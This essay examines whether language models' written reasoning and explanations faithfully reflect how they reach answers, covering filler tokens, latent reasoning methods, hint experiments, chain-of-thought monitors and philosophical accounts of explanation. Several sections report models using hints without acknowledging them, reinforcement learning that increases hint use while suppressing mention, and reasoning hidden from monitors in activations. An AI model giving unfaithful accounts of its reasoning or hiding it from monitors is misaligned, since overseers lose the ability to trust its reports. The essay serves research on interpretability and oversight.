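The words themselves can't be helping, because counting, dots and Latin work equally well. All three add tokens, and each added token brings further activations in which the model can work on the question. The benefit grew with the amount of filler, from 49 per cent when the count stopped at 30 to 51.5 per cent at 1,000, before slipping back at 3,000. We would expect that growth if the additional activations help. The prompt did tell the model that the filler was there to give it extra space, but that instruction alone wouldn't explain why the benefit grew with more filler.

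Some of the computation behind the answer therefore apparently takes place at tokens whose meaning is unrelated to it. By the definition of a causal reason, the filler's presence is a cause of some right answers, since the model would have got them wrong without it, but its wording is not. A person who read the text as a record of the reasoning would find only a count to 300. In an ordinary chain of thought, a sentence could likewise help the answer both through what it says and through the extra computation its tokens allow.

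Filler barely lengthens the longest chain of steps in the computation, because the number of layers stays the same. The extra tokens let the model do more work in parallel, as in the quick solution to the parcel problem. Arithmetic often splits into parts that can be done this way, and on randomly generated sums Opus 4.5 improved by more, from 47 to 59 per cent. Greenblatt says that his results don't settle whether filler helps with anything except arithmetic. Filler also doesn't help every model. GPT-4.1 gained nothing on these sums, and Gemini 3 Pro fell from 53 to 32 per cent with filler, although repeating the problem raised its score to 68.

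### Feeding activations back in place of words

In 2024, Shibo Hao and colleagues introduced Coconut, a method that, unlike filler tokens, changes the model's design. Instead of writing a token at each reasoning step, the model uses its final activation directly as the next input. Training starts with written steps and replaces them with these latent steps a few at a time.

The case for such methods is partly about efficiency. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Latent Space*, a survey of the field, argue that most of the tokens in a written argument serve grammar and flow, not its logic, and that squeezing an activation into a single token discards detail. Another hope is that one vector could hold several lines of search at once, which researchers call superposition. Take a puzzle in the style of the one Hao and colleagues used:

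Rex is a dax. All daxes are both wugs and zugs, and all wugs are blickets. Is Rex a blicket or a gorple?

A model that writes its steps has to follow either "wug" or "zug" first, and may have to backtrack if it chooses badly. A vector could in principle represent both, letting the model follow every branch at once. Hao and colleagues reported signs of this. When they converted latent steps into the nearest tokens, they found the names of intermediate items in the puzzle.

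Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach tested the claim in *The Illusion of Superposition?* (April 2026). They first fed ordinary models a weighted mixture of tokens at each step instead of a single token. Within a few layers, the models treated the mixture almost exactly as they would have treated its most likely token, so the alternatives were lost. They attribute this to training on next-token prediction, which teaches a model to settle on one token in its last layers.

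They then trained models with Coconut and deleted the latent steps to see whether the answers suffered.

| Model | How it learned | Correct with latent steps | Correct without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Coconut after ordinary training | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| SmolLM2, 135 million weights | Coconut after ordinary training | 93.3% | 92.3% |
| Two-layer transformer | Latent steps from scratch | 94.5% | 13.8% |
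| Twelve-layer transformer | Latent steps from scratch | 91.2% | 34.1% |

Among the models that had ordinary training first, the largest drop was one percentage point. Their final answer was already dominant at the first latent step and remained so. They had apparently found it in a single forward pass and then copied it through the later steps, even though Hao and colleagues had designed the puzzle to reward searching several paths.

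Only the models trained from scratch showed signs of superposition. At each step they favoured the right next item but left substantial probability on its wrong neighbours. These were small models with a vocabulary of 40 tokens, and the size of the drop in accuracy without latent steps is unstable. Over three runs of a two-layer model, accuracy without them averaged 31 per cent. A deeper, narrower eight-layer version with the same number of weights scored 82 per cent with latent steps and 73 without, so the latent steps helped only a little. It is also hard to tell whether a model is following two branches or is uncertain which one is right. Seeing the model extend both branches at the next step would be evidence of a real search.

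Latent reasoning has been hard to scale up for a related reason. Xiong, Garg and colleagues (2026) point out in *SuperThoughts* that written steps give training a target at every token, whereas nobody can say what a latent step should contain. In their method, the model takes in two tokens packed into one vector at each step and predicts the next two. This cut a small maths model's accuracy on a standard test from 72.4 to 55.6 per cent. Letting the model go back to single tokens wherever it was unsure brought accuracy up to 73.0 per cent, with reasoning still about a third shorter.

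### DiffusionGemma

DiffusionGemma, which Google DeepMind released in 2026, is a more capable model that passes vectors from one step to the next. It starts with a block of random tokens and revises the whole block in up to 48 rounds, instead of writing from left to right. Between rounds it passes on its current tokens and, for each position, a mixture of tokens weighted by the probability it assigns to each.

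In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) calculated the model's opaque serial depth with and without the assumption that people can read what passes between rounds.

| Model | Upper bound on depth | Compared with Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4, which has the same underlying network | 21,235 | 1 |
| DiffusionGemma, if the mixtures are unreadable | 608,016 | 28.6 times |
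| DiffusionGemma, if the mixtures are readable | 23,571 | 1.1 times |

The middle figure assumes the model runs all 48 rounds. It usually stops after 12 to 16, which would make the figure about a third as large. Even so, nearly all the difference depends on whether the mixtures can be put into words.

Engels and colleagues tested this by reducing each mixture to the few tokens with a probability above 3 per cent. The model did as well as before on tests of coding, maths and science. Most of the remaining tokens were guesses at the final word in that position or one close by. Even in the first rounds, fewer than 15 per cent were anything else. Keeping the eight most likely tokens also preserved performance, but many of those were unrelated words. These are probably noise, though the researchers can't rule out that they carry information.

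The order of events is harder to follow than in ordinary text. When asked how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800, with the answer to come before the reasoning, the model first wrote 9, then filled in the square roots further along and went back to change the answer to 8. At one stage it held two overlapping versions of the sentence, one with a two-digit answer and one with a single-digit answer, so each later word was one place further along in the first version than in the second. The individual tokens were readable, but it took some work to piece together the two sentences.

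In another case, the prompt asked for a sequence in which each number depends on earlier ones, with the word "Gold" in place of any final digit 3. DiffusionGemma first wrote the 3, used it to work out the numbers that followed, and then replaced it. The 3 was a causal reason for the later numbers, but it is visible only in the intermediate drafts, not in the output.

Engels and colleagues warn that much of this depends on the model's design. DiffusionGemma's mixtures are made of tokens, which keeps them close to words. A model that passed on arbitrary vectors might be far more opaque.

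### Whether unwritten steps can be described

The filler experiment shows that a model can compute an answer without meaningful words, but it leaves open whether words could describe the computation. Words already describe some unwritten reasoning well, such as the step from Dallas to Texas. Engels and colleagues cite similar successes with models that compress written steps into vectors. Other researchers translated these vectors into tokens, and editing the vectors changed the models' behaviour as expected.

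Coconut's latent steps could be translated into words, but the words probably gave the wrong explanation of the answer. The steps contained names of intermediate items, which suggested a search through the puzzle. In the models that Rizvi-Martel and colleagues adapted from ordinary ones, deleting those steps left the answers almost unchanged, so it would be unfaithful to explain those models' answers as the result of that search.

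Both studies translated activations with the logit lens, which also limited what they could detect. It applies a model's last operation to an earlier activation to see which tokens it favours, so it can reveal a choice between "wug" and "zug", but not one between two strategies that no single token names. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues found that real mixtures often combined trivial alternatives, such as two kinds of bracket, and suggest that useful superposition would have to be over whole strategies. They also suspect that the main benefit of latent steps may be that they can represent results that match no word. Such a state would look like noise through the logit lens. A longer phrase, such as "try the small cases first", might still describe it, but finding that description would take a verbaliser or experiments on the activation.

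In *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026) compared written and latent reasoning by testing how well monitors could tell whether a model had relied on a hint in maths problems and general questions. The monitors' success depended more on the type of task and their access to the model's internals than on whether the model had written out its steps. In that setting, unwritten reasoning was still accessible to someone who could examine the activations.

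As unwritten reasoning grows, length may become a bigger obstacle to explaining it than vocabulary. o3-mini takes about 1,500 tokens, or two or three pages, to write out a solution to a problem at GPT-5.5's limit. But GPT-5.5 may reach the same answer by a different method, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did when it added without carrying. The parcel problem shows how much the method can affect the length. Following one parcel produces a list of 256 names. The quick method takes a few sentences to explain, but a full record of its results would fill eight lists of a thousand names each.

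## Whether a missing reason is unsayable or only unsaid

A language model's explanation can omit a reason because no words exist for it, because the model has no access to it when writing the explanation, or because training hasn't taught the model to report it. Only the first would show a limit of language, since the other two are limits of the model. Similarly, a guest who leaves a party early because the kitchen smells odd might give some other reason because she has no word for the smell, didn't notice that it made her uneasy, or habitually keeps such things to herself.

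### Hints that models follow without mentioning

The most-studied omissions come from experiments with hints. Researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint added, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours option A. If the hint makes the model switch to A, the hint is a causal reason for the answer. They then check whether the model's chain of thought mentions the hint.

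Miles Turpin and colleagues made this kind of test well known in 2023. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) recounts that they added biasing features to prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. These features shifted the models' answers without appearing in their chains of thought. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues tested two reasoning models, which are trained to write long chains of thought before answering. They used six kinds of hint, including an expert's opinion, the answer hidden in the question's metadata, and a notice that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. The chains that omitted the hint were longer than the others, so brevity doesn't explain the omission.

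The missing reason fits in one sentence: "I chose A because the professor did." The researchers wrote the hints themselves, and the model had them in its prompt. So these omissions are not evidence that the reason can't be put into words.

Young repeated the test on 12 open models with 498 questions and found 10,276 cases in which a hint had influenced the answer. The share of these cases in which the model acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's training method and family predicted this rate better than its size did. These figures are rough, because three ways of classifying the same reasoning chains gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. For hints that appealed to someone's opinion, two of the methods agreed barely more often than chance.

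A keyword search found that the models acknowledged the hint in about 87.5 per cent of their chains of thought but only 28.6 per cent of their final answers. Young suggests that the models recognise the influence and suppress it. A more ordinary explanation is that final answers are written for users and leave out most of the working. Either way, the model had already put the hint into words before it wrote the answer.

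Cornish and Rogers, whose work Young cites, tested DeepSeek-R1 on 445 logic puzzles and found that it also treated hints differently, acknowledging harmful ones 94.6 per cent of the time and helpful ones less than 2 per cent. It could describe both kinds equally well, so the difference probably comes from what it learned to report. Training can also make models use hints more without making them report hints more. When Chen and colleagues used reinforcement learning that led models to exploit hints more, the models mentioned them less than 2 per cent of the time. This isn't surprising if the training rewards only the final answer, because the model then gets no reward for saying how it got there.

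Researchers often call a chain of thought unfaithful if it omits the hint. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that an omission alone doesn't justify this conclusion. Omitting the professor makes the explanation incomplete, but it becomes unfaithful only if the model also invents an argument for A and presents it as the reason.

### Clues that take written work

A model can take in "the answer is A" within a single forward pass, so it doesn't need to write anything about it. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined whether chains of thought (CoT) are more revealing when the model does need to write.

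Its researchers used maths problems with whole-number answers that the model had got wrong in all ten attempts. They then added a clue to the answer, so a correct reply almost certainly came from the clue. They wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty. In one, a note attached to some code gave the answer as the number of characters in a line of dummy Latin, plus 4,002. The line has 54 characters, so the answer is 4,056. The researchers measured each clue's difficulty by having the model solve it without writing any steps. The three kinds of clue they copied from Anthropic's earlier work all counted as trivial, because the model could solve them at least 99 per cent of the time.

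METR judged the models' chains of thought by two standards. The strict one required the model to acknowledge using the clue, and models often failed it even when the clue was hard. The relaxed one also accepted a chain of thought that showed every major step from the clue to the answer. A model that claimed to have dreamed that it should multiply 8 by 2 and add 7 would pass the relaxed standard but not the strict one. In 21,272 runs where the model couldn't use the clue without writing out its reasoning, METR found only three that plausibly failed the relaxed standard.

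They also gave the problem, the chain of thought and the final output to another model, OpenAI's o3, without showing it the clue. It detected 99.3 per cent of the cases in which the original model had used a clue, and correctly identified 96.2 per cent of those in which it hadn't. It did about as well with trivial clues. If a model gets stuck on a problem and then suddenly produces the right answer, its chain of thought is suspicious even if the model doesn't mention where the answer came from.

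These results may be somewhat too favorable. Without encouragement, the models often ignored the clues, so METR used a prompt that pushed them to use clues, which may also have made them mention clues more. The tested models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen3 235B, also date from 2025. As models get better at reasoning without writing out their steps, more clues will become trivial for them, and the relaxed standard will protect against fewer omissions.

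### People who misreport their reasons

Psychologists have found similar gaps in people. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes an experiment in which interviewers posing as consumer researchers asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody mentioned position as a reason. When the interviewers asked whether position could have mattered, nearly everyone denied it.

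These people had the words they needed, since "It was on the right" is easy to say. In their other experiments, Nisbett and Wilson took care to study influences that were nearly all verbal themselves. In one, 81 students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name a detergent, with "Tide" as the expected answer. Across eight such tests, learning the related pairs doubled the frequency of the expected answers from 10 to 20 per cent. Almost all the students could remember the pairs, but they explained their answers by saying, for example, that Tide was the best-known detergent or that their mothers used it.

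Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people asked for their reasons often judge which causes would be plausible rather than consult a memory of how they decided. They pointed out that outsiders who only read a description of an experiment predicted much the same influences as the participants reported, including the wrong ones. A model that says it carried the 1 when adding 36 and 59 may likewise be giving the usual explanation of addition.

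The experiments have weaknesses, some of which Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged. People may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. In the word-pair experiment, 10 per cent of students gave the expected word without learning the pairs, so about half of those who gave it after learning them would have done so anyway. Some of these students may have been right when they said they gave the word because their mothers used that detergent.

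Ben Newell and David Shanks, in *Unconscious influences on decision making* (2014), questioned whether position was the cause. Shoppers may have inspected the stockings from left to right and switched to the next pair whenever it was at least as good. Position would then affect the choice only through this rule, and a shopper could honestly deny having preferred the right-hand side. But this doesn't explain why nobody mentioned the rule. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that the experiment tested whether people knew what had caused their decision process, whereas introspection is about the process itself. That may be an adequate defense of introspection, but someone who wants to know why a model gave an answer is asking about causes.

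People also had no good reason to prefer any pair of stockings, so any reason they gave about quality was bound to be wrong. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, studied choices where people did have reasons. Each participant made 100 choices between two homes or two films that differed in nine attributes, such as size and kitchen quality for the homes. Afterwards, participants reported how much weight they had given each attribute. The average correlation between these reports and the weights estimated from their choices was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes, and 0.57 for films. Decision scientists had predicted 0.44 for the homes.

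Morris and colleagues tested whether participants knew how they had chosen or were inferring it from their choices. They showed the same choices to observers and paid them for accuracy. The observers' correlations were lower than the participants' by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films. So people seem to have some access to how they choose, at least when they know in advance, as these participants did, to pay attention to it. Researchers can also compare a language model with an observer in this way.

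### Whether models have access to their own states

A model can mention a hint because it sees the hint in the prompt and guesses that it mattered. To test for access, researchers need a cause that isn't in the text. Anthropic's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a way to create one, called concept injection. The researchers recorded a model's activations when they asked it about a word such as "bread" and subtracted its average activations for other words. They added the difference to the model's activations in a new conversation, told the model that they might have injected a thought, and asked whether it noticed one.

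Claude Opus 4.1 reported an injected thought and named the concept in about 20 per cent of trials at the most favourable layer and injection strength. In 100 trials without an injection, none of Anthropic's publicly released models reported an injected thought, though some versions trained to avoid refusing requests often did. The same injections didn't make Opus answer yes to unrelated questions, so its reports weren't just a general tendency to say yes. It also reported the thought before writing the word, so it couldn't have worked out the answer by reading its own output. But it had been told what to look for. When the researchers asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, just 2 of 50 trials suggested any awareness of the injection.

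The researchers started from a list of words, so every concept had an English name. The 80 per cent failure rate can't be due to missing vocabulary, which suggests that the model either has poor access to the concepts or doesn't use the access it has.

A model can have access to one of its states and still give a false account of why that state arose. In another experiment, the researchers put an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's reply and asked whether it had meant to say it. The model normally said it was an accident. When they injected the concept of bread before that point, the model more often said the word was intentional and made up a reason for having thought of bread. Injecting the concept after the word had no similar effect, so the model's answer depended on its earlier state.

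### Training a model to report

If a model leaves out a reason only because nobody taught it to report such reasons, training should fix the problem. Li and colleagues tested this by intervening on a model and training a copy of it to predict the results in words. In the hint task, they asked Qwen multiple-choice questions with and without "Hint: A" or a similar line. The copy had to say whether the hint would change the answer and, if so, to what. They also trained a Llama model of about the same size to explain Qwen. The table shows how often both parts of the explanation were right.

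| What the model had to predict | Qwen, trained on itself | Llama, trained on Qwen | Qwen, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| The effect of a hint | 83.4% | 58.1% | 8.9% |
| The effect of replacing an activation | 64.0% | 54.1% | 5.0% |

Without training, Qwen predicted that the answer would change in only 8.6 per cent of cases, although it changed in about half. Training removed most of this error, so in this task the reason could be put into words, even though the untrained model had not done so.

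A trained Qwen also explained Qwen better than a trained Llama did, which Li and colleagues take as evidence of privileged access. But similarity may be enough to explain this result, because a copy of Qwen tends to reach the same answers as Qwen and can predict them without observing how they were produced. When the task was to describe what activates a feature inside Llama-3.1-8B, the earlier Llama-3-8B scored 77.0 out of 100, about the same as Llama-3.1-8B (76.2). Qwen scored 70.3. A Llama with 70 billion weights scored only 74.1, so resemblance to the model being explained seems to matter more than general ability for this task.

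### A procedure for telling the causes apart

These experiments suggest how to diagnose a missing reason:

1. Find the cause by intervention. Change part of the input or an activation, and check that the output changes.
2. Have someone who has studied the network from outside state the cause in words.
3. Give the statement to a reader who hasn't seen the results, and check that she can predict the network's output in new cases.
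4. Train the model to report causes of this kind, and test it on cases left out of the training.

| Diagnosis | Stating the cause from outside | Predictions by a reader | Reports after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| No words for the reason | Fails, or gives only a rough label | Fail | No accurate statement to train on |
| No access to the reason | Succeeds | Succeed | Fail |
| No training to report it | Succeeds | Succeed | Succeed |

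All three diagnoses require the intervention to succeed. Without a successful intervention, nobody knows which reason is missing, and that is still the case for the network that distinguishes men's eyes from women's.

The hints pass every step of the procedure, at least for Qwen. Claude 3.5 Haiku's method of addition, which researchers described from outside and tested, passes the first three steps. Nobody has reported training that model to describe its method, so its false account could be due to a lack of access to the method or a lack of training. AlphaZero's chess concepts, which nobody could define exactly, are the best candidates for reasons that language lacks the words to express.

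When researchers can't state the cause of a network's output, the language may lack a word for it, or the explanation may be too long to state. To find out which, a researcher can coin a word and teach it to readers through examples. If the readers can then predict the network's output, the language was missing a word, but if they can do so only with a long list of ordinary descriptions, the problem is length.

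Outside descriptions can also be wrong. *Did I Faithfully Say What I Thought?* (Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues, 2025) proposes comparing a model's explanation with readings of its activations. If a model answers "Sweden" to a question about the film *Persona* and explains that Ingmar Bergman directed it, the method checks whether Bergman appears in the activations at the relevant points. Agreement is encouraging, but the reading may be mistaken. Only an intervention, such as replacing Bergman with a Danish director inside the network, would show that the name affected the answer.

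The results of training are the hardest to interpret. If the model still can't report the cause, it may lack access, or it may need more examples. Lack of access is more likely if a verbaliser can read the cause from the model's activations but the model can't report it after similar training. If training succeeds, the model may have learned a general theory of how models like it behave, much as Nisbett and Wilson's participants relied on theories of how people behave. Training a different model on the same examples helps to check for this, as does injecting a cause that the text gives no sign of. Training might also create access that the model didn't have before. That would help to get true reports in future, but it wouldn't explain why the original model didn't report the cause.

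## Whether an explanation can be faithful but incomplete

Any readable explanation of a large network will leave out most of the computation, whether a researcher or the model itself writes it. Suzuki and Wang advise explaining only the parts that matter. This works only if an explanation can omit most of a computation and still be true of the part it describes, which some critics doubt.

### Rudin's objection

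Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that explanations of complicated models must be wrong. She uses "explanation" to mean a second, simpler model that imitates the first. If the simpler model agreed with the complicated one on every input, people could use it instead. So if they still need the complicated model, the explanation must be wrong on at least one input, much as Rao's theorem implies.

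Users also can't tell where an explanation model is wrong. If it agrees with the original model 90 per cent of the time, a tenth of its explanations are wrong, and a user doesn't know whether hers is one of them. Rudin concludes that she can trust neither the explanation nor the original model.

An explanation can be false even if it agrees with the model on every output. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores, found that this model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of the same. Rudin replies that COMPAS may use only age and criminal history, which are correlated with race in the data. A model that uses race could then predict the scores well, but "You got a high score because you are black" would be a false explanation of a COMPAS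 score.

She also objects that explanations can leave out too much. In one of her examples, one heat map shows an image network's evidence that a picture contains a Siberian husky, and another shows its evidence that the same picture contains a flute. The two maps look essentially the same. Both may correctly show which parts of the picture the network uses, but neither explains why its output was "husky".

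Rudin proposes using models that people can read. She reports that a model with three rules, based on age and past crimes, predicts new arrests as accurately as COMPAS. This is a good argument for courts and lenders, whose data consist of a modest number of meaningful variables. But nobody has a comparably simple model that can write essays, so people who want to understand a language model have to settle for partial explanations.

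### False claims and missing claims

Like Rao's theorem, Rudin's argument applies only to explanations that give an output for every input. The explanation "The model answered 'Austin' because Dallas is in Texas" gives no output for questions about France, which is different from giving a wrong output.

A small example makes the difference clear. Suppose a lender calculates

score = 3a + 2b + 0.5c − 4

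and accepts applicants who score above 0. Here *a* is 1 for people with a steady income, *b* is 1 for people who live in a postcode on the lender's list, and *c* is 1 for people who have a savings account with the lender. Otherwise each is 0. Ann meets all three conditions.

| Change to Ann's application | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | Accept |
| No steady income | −1.5 | Refuse |
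| Postcode not on the list | −0.5 | Refuse |
| No savings account | 1.0 | Accept |

Suppose a neural network approved Ann's loan because of her steady income and her postcode, and would have approved it without her savings account. "Ann got the loan because of her steady income" is then true but incomplete. Saying she got it because of her savings account would be false. Saying she got it only because of her steady income would also be false, because "only" denies that her postcode mattered.

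A fuller explanation is that the lender accepts everyone who has a steady income and lives in a listed postcode, and no one else. This rule is right for all eight possible applicants, because people who meet both conditions score at least 1 and everyone else scores −0.5 or less. It fully explains the lender's decisions but not its scores, since it leaves out the savings account, the weights and the scores themselves. Rudin would rightly tell this lender to replace the formula with the rule.

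### Explanations as parts of a longer account

Philosophers of science have long had to deal with incomplete explanations, because all scientific explanations are incomplete. Railton (1981), in *Probability, Explanation, and Information*, imagines an "ideal explanatory text" for each event that would describe every cause, every link between causes, and the mechanisms and laws involved. Such a text might be infinitely long, and nobody will ever write one. Railton suggests that a statement explains an event to the extent that it helps someone answer questions about this text correctly. "The Geiger counter is clicking because that rock contains uranium" leaves out radioactive decay and how the counter works, but it correctly states a central part of the text.

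On this view, statements can be more or less explanatory, and there is no sharp line between explaining and failing to explain. Scientists aim to be able to supply whichever part of the full text someone asks for, rather than to write all of it.

Railton's ideal text describes events at every level of analysis. For a neural network, a printout of the weights and the arithmetic would cover a large part of it. For the sum 36 + 59, the text would include all the multiplications and also the statement that one path estimates the total while another finds the last digit, so that statement is part of the full account rather than a crude substitute for it.

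The philosopher David Lewis similarly argues in *Causal Explanation* that to explain an event is to give some information about its causal history. An icy road, a bald tyre, a drunk driver and a blind corner may all have contributed to a car crash. Someone who blames the tyre and someone who blames the driver need not disagree, because both are describing parts of the same history. Lewis holds that why-questions always get partial answers, unlike questions such as "Who did it?", which a single name can answer completely.

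Lewis lists several ways an explanation can be unsatisfactory, and he treats falsehood and lack of information as separate faults. Claude 3.5 Haiku's statement that it carried the 1 was false, whereas "I added the numbers" would have been true but uninformative. An explanation can also be right by luck, when the speaker had no good reason to believe it, or it can fail to correct a false belief the listener already had. The explanation Ann was given, that she got the loan because of her income, has this last fault if she assumes that lenders ignore where people live. It is true, but it leaves her assumption uncorrected.

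These accounts require very little of an explanation. Railton accepts that even the statement "the ideal text is more than a hundred words long" is slightly explanatory. Which parts an explanation should include depends on what the listener is asking.

### Why this output and not another

Many why-questions contain a contrast, even if it is unstated. In *Making a Difference*, the philosopher Peter Lipton describes a famine in India. A drought may explain why the famine happened this year rather than last year, while a lack of food reserves explains why it happened in India rather than in another country with a drought. If we ask why a language model answered "Austin" rather than "Sacramento", the reason is that Dallas is in Texas. If we ask why it answered "Austin" rather than "Houston", the reason is that the prompt asked for a capital. Neither answer needs to mention the other's reason.

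Lewis thought that to explain why one thing happened rather than another, one must give a cause of the first that would not have been a cause of the second. For example, he visited Monash University rather than Oxford because Monash had invited him. Lipton objects that if Oxford had also invited him, the Monash invitation would still pass this test but would no longer explain his choice. Lipton instead requires a cause that is present in one case, with nothing corresponding to it in the other.

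Suppose Ben, like Ann, has a steady income and a savings account, but his postcode is not on the list. He scores −0.5 and the lender refuses him. If Ann asks why she got a loan and Ben did not, the lender can't answer by mentioning her income, because Ben has one too. The only difference is the postcode. By asking about the right contrast, Ann gets a reason that the lender could leave out when she asked only about herself. Rudin's heat maps fail in the same way as the answer about income. If the map for "husky" looks like the map for "flute", it can't explain why the network chose one over the other.

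Lipton acknowledges that his account is incomplete. It doesn't cover, for example, what to do when two cases differ in several ways at once, as they usually do. He suggests that people would prefer to compare a case with itself in circumstances where the effect did not occur, and that they use a second case only because they can't do this. Researchers studying a neural network can come close by running the same prompt repeatedly, changing one thing each time, until the output changes.

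### Detail that explanations are better without

Leaving out detail can improve an explanation. The Brains Blog's *Proportionality* (2021) retells philosopher Stephen Yablo's 1992 example of a pigeon called Sophie, who has learned to peck only at red targets. She sees a scarlet target and pecks. "She pecked because it was scarlet" is more specific than "She pecked because it was red", but a worse explanation, because it leaves out that she would have pecked at any other shade of red.

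Yablo makes this precise in a later paper, *Superproportionality and Mind-Body Relations*, with the idea of screening off. One possible cause, *x*, screens off another, *y*, if the effect would still have happened had *x* occurred without *y*. Sophie would still have pecked if the target had been red but not scarlet, so its being red screens off its being scarlet. Yablo argues that a cause should be proportional to its effect, meaning enough to produce the effect and containing nothing unnecessary.

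By this standard, "The model answered 'Austin' because its activation consisted of exactly these 4,000 numbers" is too specific, since many other activations would have led to the same answer. The explanation "because it represented Texas" leaves out nearly all the numbers but gives a better idea of what would have changed the answer.

Yablo holds that it is false to say scarlet caused Sophie to peck. Woodward (2018), in *Explanatory autonomy*, treats the claim as true, because changing the target from scarlet to green would stop her pecking, but as less informative. *Causal Exclusion and the Limits of Proportionality* argues that requiring causes to be proportional is a mistake. Yablo and Woodward disagree about whether the extra detail makes an explanation false, but neither thinks the explanation needs it.

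Woodward also describes when people can safely leave out detail. He calls a detail conditionally irrelevant if changing it can change the outcome, but not while certain other factors stay fixed. For example, the motions of molecules affect how a gas behaves, but once its temperature and other large-scale properties are fixed, changes in those motions make almost no difference to its large-scale behaviour. The lender's scores work the same way. Changing Ann's score from 1.5 to −0.5 would change the decision, but with her income and postcode fixed, her score can only be 1.5 or 1.0, and the lender accepts her either way. The rule about income and postcodes can therefore leave out the score.

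This suggests that, for a given question, we can define the omitted part of the computation as harmless if changing it doesn't change the answer while everything the explanation mentions stays fixed.

Woodward accepts that complete irrelevance may be rare, and that some systems may have no manageable set of factors that makes the remaining detail irrelevant. A short explanation would then be impossible. A Go network's choice between two good moves may be such a case.

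He adds that scientists need an explanation they can set out. In the 1950s, the physicist Richard Feynman said he didn't understand superconductivity, even though it follows in principle from the theory of electrons he had helped create. Similarly, someone can have a complete printout of a model's weights and still not understand why the model answered "Austin".

### Explanations that are false on purpose

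Will Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, goes further and defends the imitating models that Rudin rejects. Critics say these models offer only rationalisations, because they work differently from the systems they imitate. Fleisher replies that scientists also use models that misrepresent their subject, and people gain real understanding from them. For instance, the simplest theory of gases treats molecules as points that take up no space. Real molecules do take up space, but their size makes little difference to the pressure in a car tyre.

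The comparison is good but limited. A false assumption of this kind does little harm if users know it is false and it barely affects the answer to their question. ProPublica's model of COMPAS may have met neither condition. Readers took it to show that COMPAS itself used race, and whether it did was what they wanted to know.

A deliberate falsehood can often be turned into a true statement by claiming less. For example, "COMPAS's scores are close to those of a formula that uses race" can be true whether or not COMPAS uses race. Rudin similarly recommends calling such results "summaries of predictions" and keeping the word "explanation" for accounts of what the model computes. That would avoid confusing the two, but someone who wants to know why COMPAS gave a particular score would still have no answer.

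### Degrees of faithfulness

Lyu and colleagues take their definition of faithfulness from a 2020 paper by Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg, *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that researchers should stop treating faithfulness as all or nothing. Someone can nearly always find an input on which an explanation method goes wrong, so nearly every method fails a strict standard, which makes the standard no help in choosing between them. They suggest measuring how faithful a method is for a particular model and task, or for a particular range of inputs.

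A single claim, such as "Ann's income made a difference", is either true or false. Faithfulness becomes a matter of degree when an explanation makes several claims, only some of which are true, or makes a general claim that holds for most inputs but not all.

Measuring faithfulness separately for different inputs partly answers Rudin's complaint about the explanation that is right 90 per cent of the time. Suppose it is right for all the inputs in one group, which make up 80 per cent of the total, and for half of the rest. The overall figure is

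0.8 × 100% + 0.2 × 50% = 90%

Explanations are reliable for inputs in the larger group but no better than chance for those in the smaller one, so knowing which group an input belongs to is far more useful than knowing the average reliability.

An explanation may also score low on a test because the two are about different things. Camburu (2020), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, shows that a prediction often has more than one correct explanation in terms of its inputs, and that two common types of method implicitly look for different ones. One type looks for the smallest set of inputs that guarantees the result, which for Ann is her income and her postcode. The other, based on Shapley values, gives each input a share of the credit equal to its effect averaged over every order in which the inputs could be added. Applied to Ann's *score*, the Shapley method gives her income 3 points, her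 postcode 2 and her savings account 0.5. Applied to the *decision*, it gives her income and postcode half the credit each, because the lender requires both. So "Her income mattered most" is true of the score but not of the decision.

### Testing a simple account by swapping activations

Causal abstraction is a method for testing whether a simple account of a network's intermediate steps is true. Atticus Geiger and colleagues applied it to neural networks in 2021. Suppose a network adds three numbers correctly. One researcher thinks it adds the first two and then the third, while another thinks it adds the last two and then the first. Both accounts predict the same total for every input, so the researchers can't tell from the outputs which account is true.

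1. The researcher runs the network on 1 + 2 + 3 and on 4 + 5 + 7.
2. She takes the activation that she believes holds the sum of the first two numbers. In the second run, that sum is 9. She copies this activation into the first run, in place of the original.
3. If she is right, the network should now answer 9 + 3 = 12. If the activation really holds the sum of the last two numbers, which is 12 in the second run, it should answer 1 + 12 = 13.
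4. She repeats this for many pairs of sums and counts how often her account predicts the answer.

The result is called interchange intervention accuracy:

accuracy = swaps after which the network gives the answer the account predicts / all swaps

The account can score 100 per cent even though it omits how the network represents and adds numbers. It would be incomplete, but it would have passed a strict test of the claims it does make. A lower score has to be compared with guessing. Guessing on yes-or-no questions would get about half of them right, so a score of 85 per cent is only 70 per cent of the way from chance to a perfect score.

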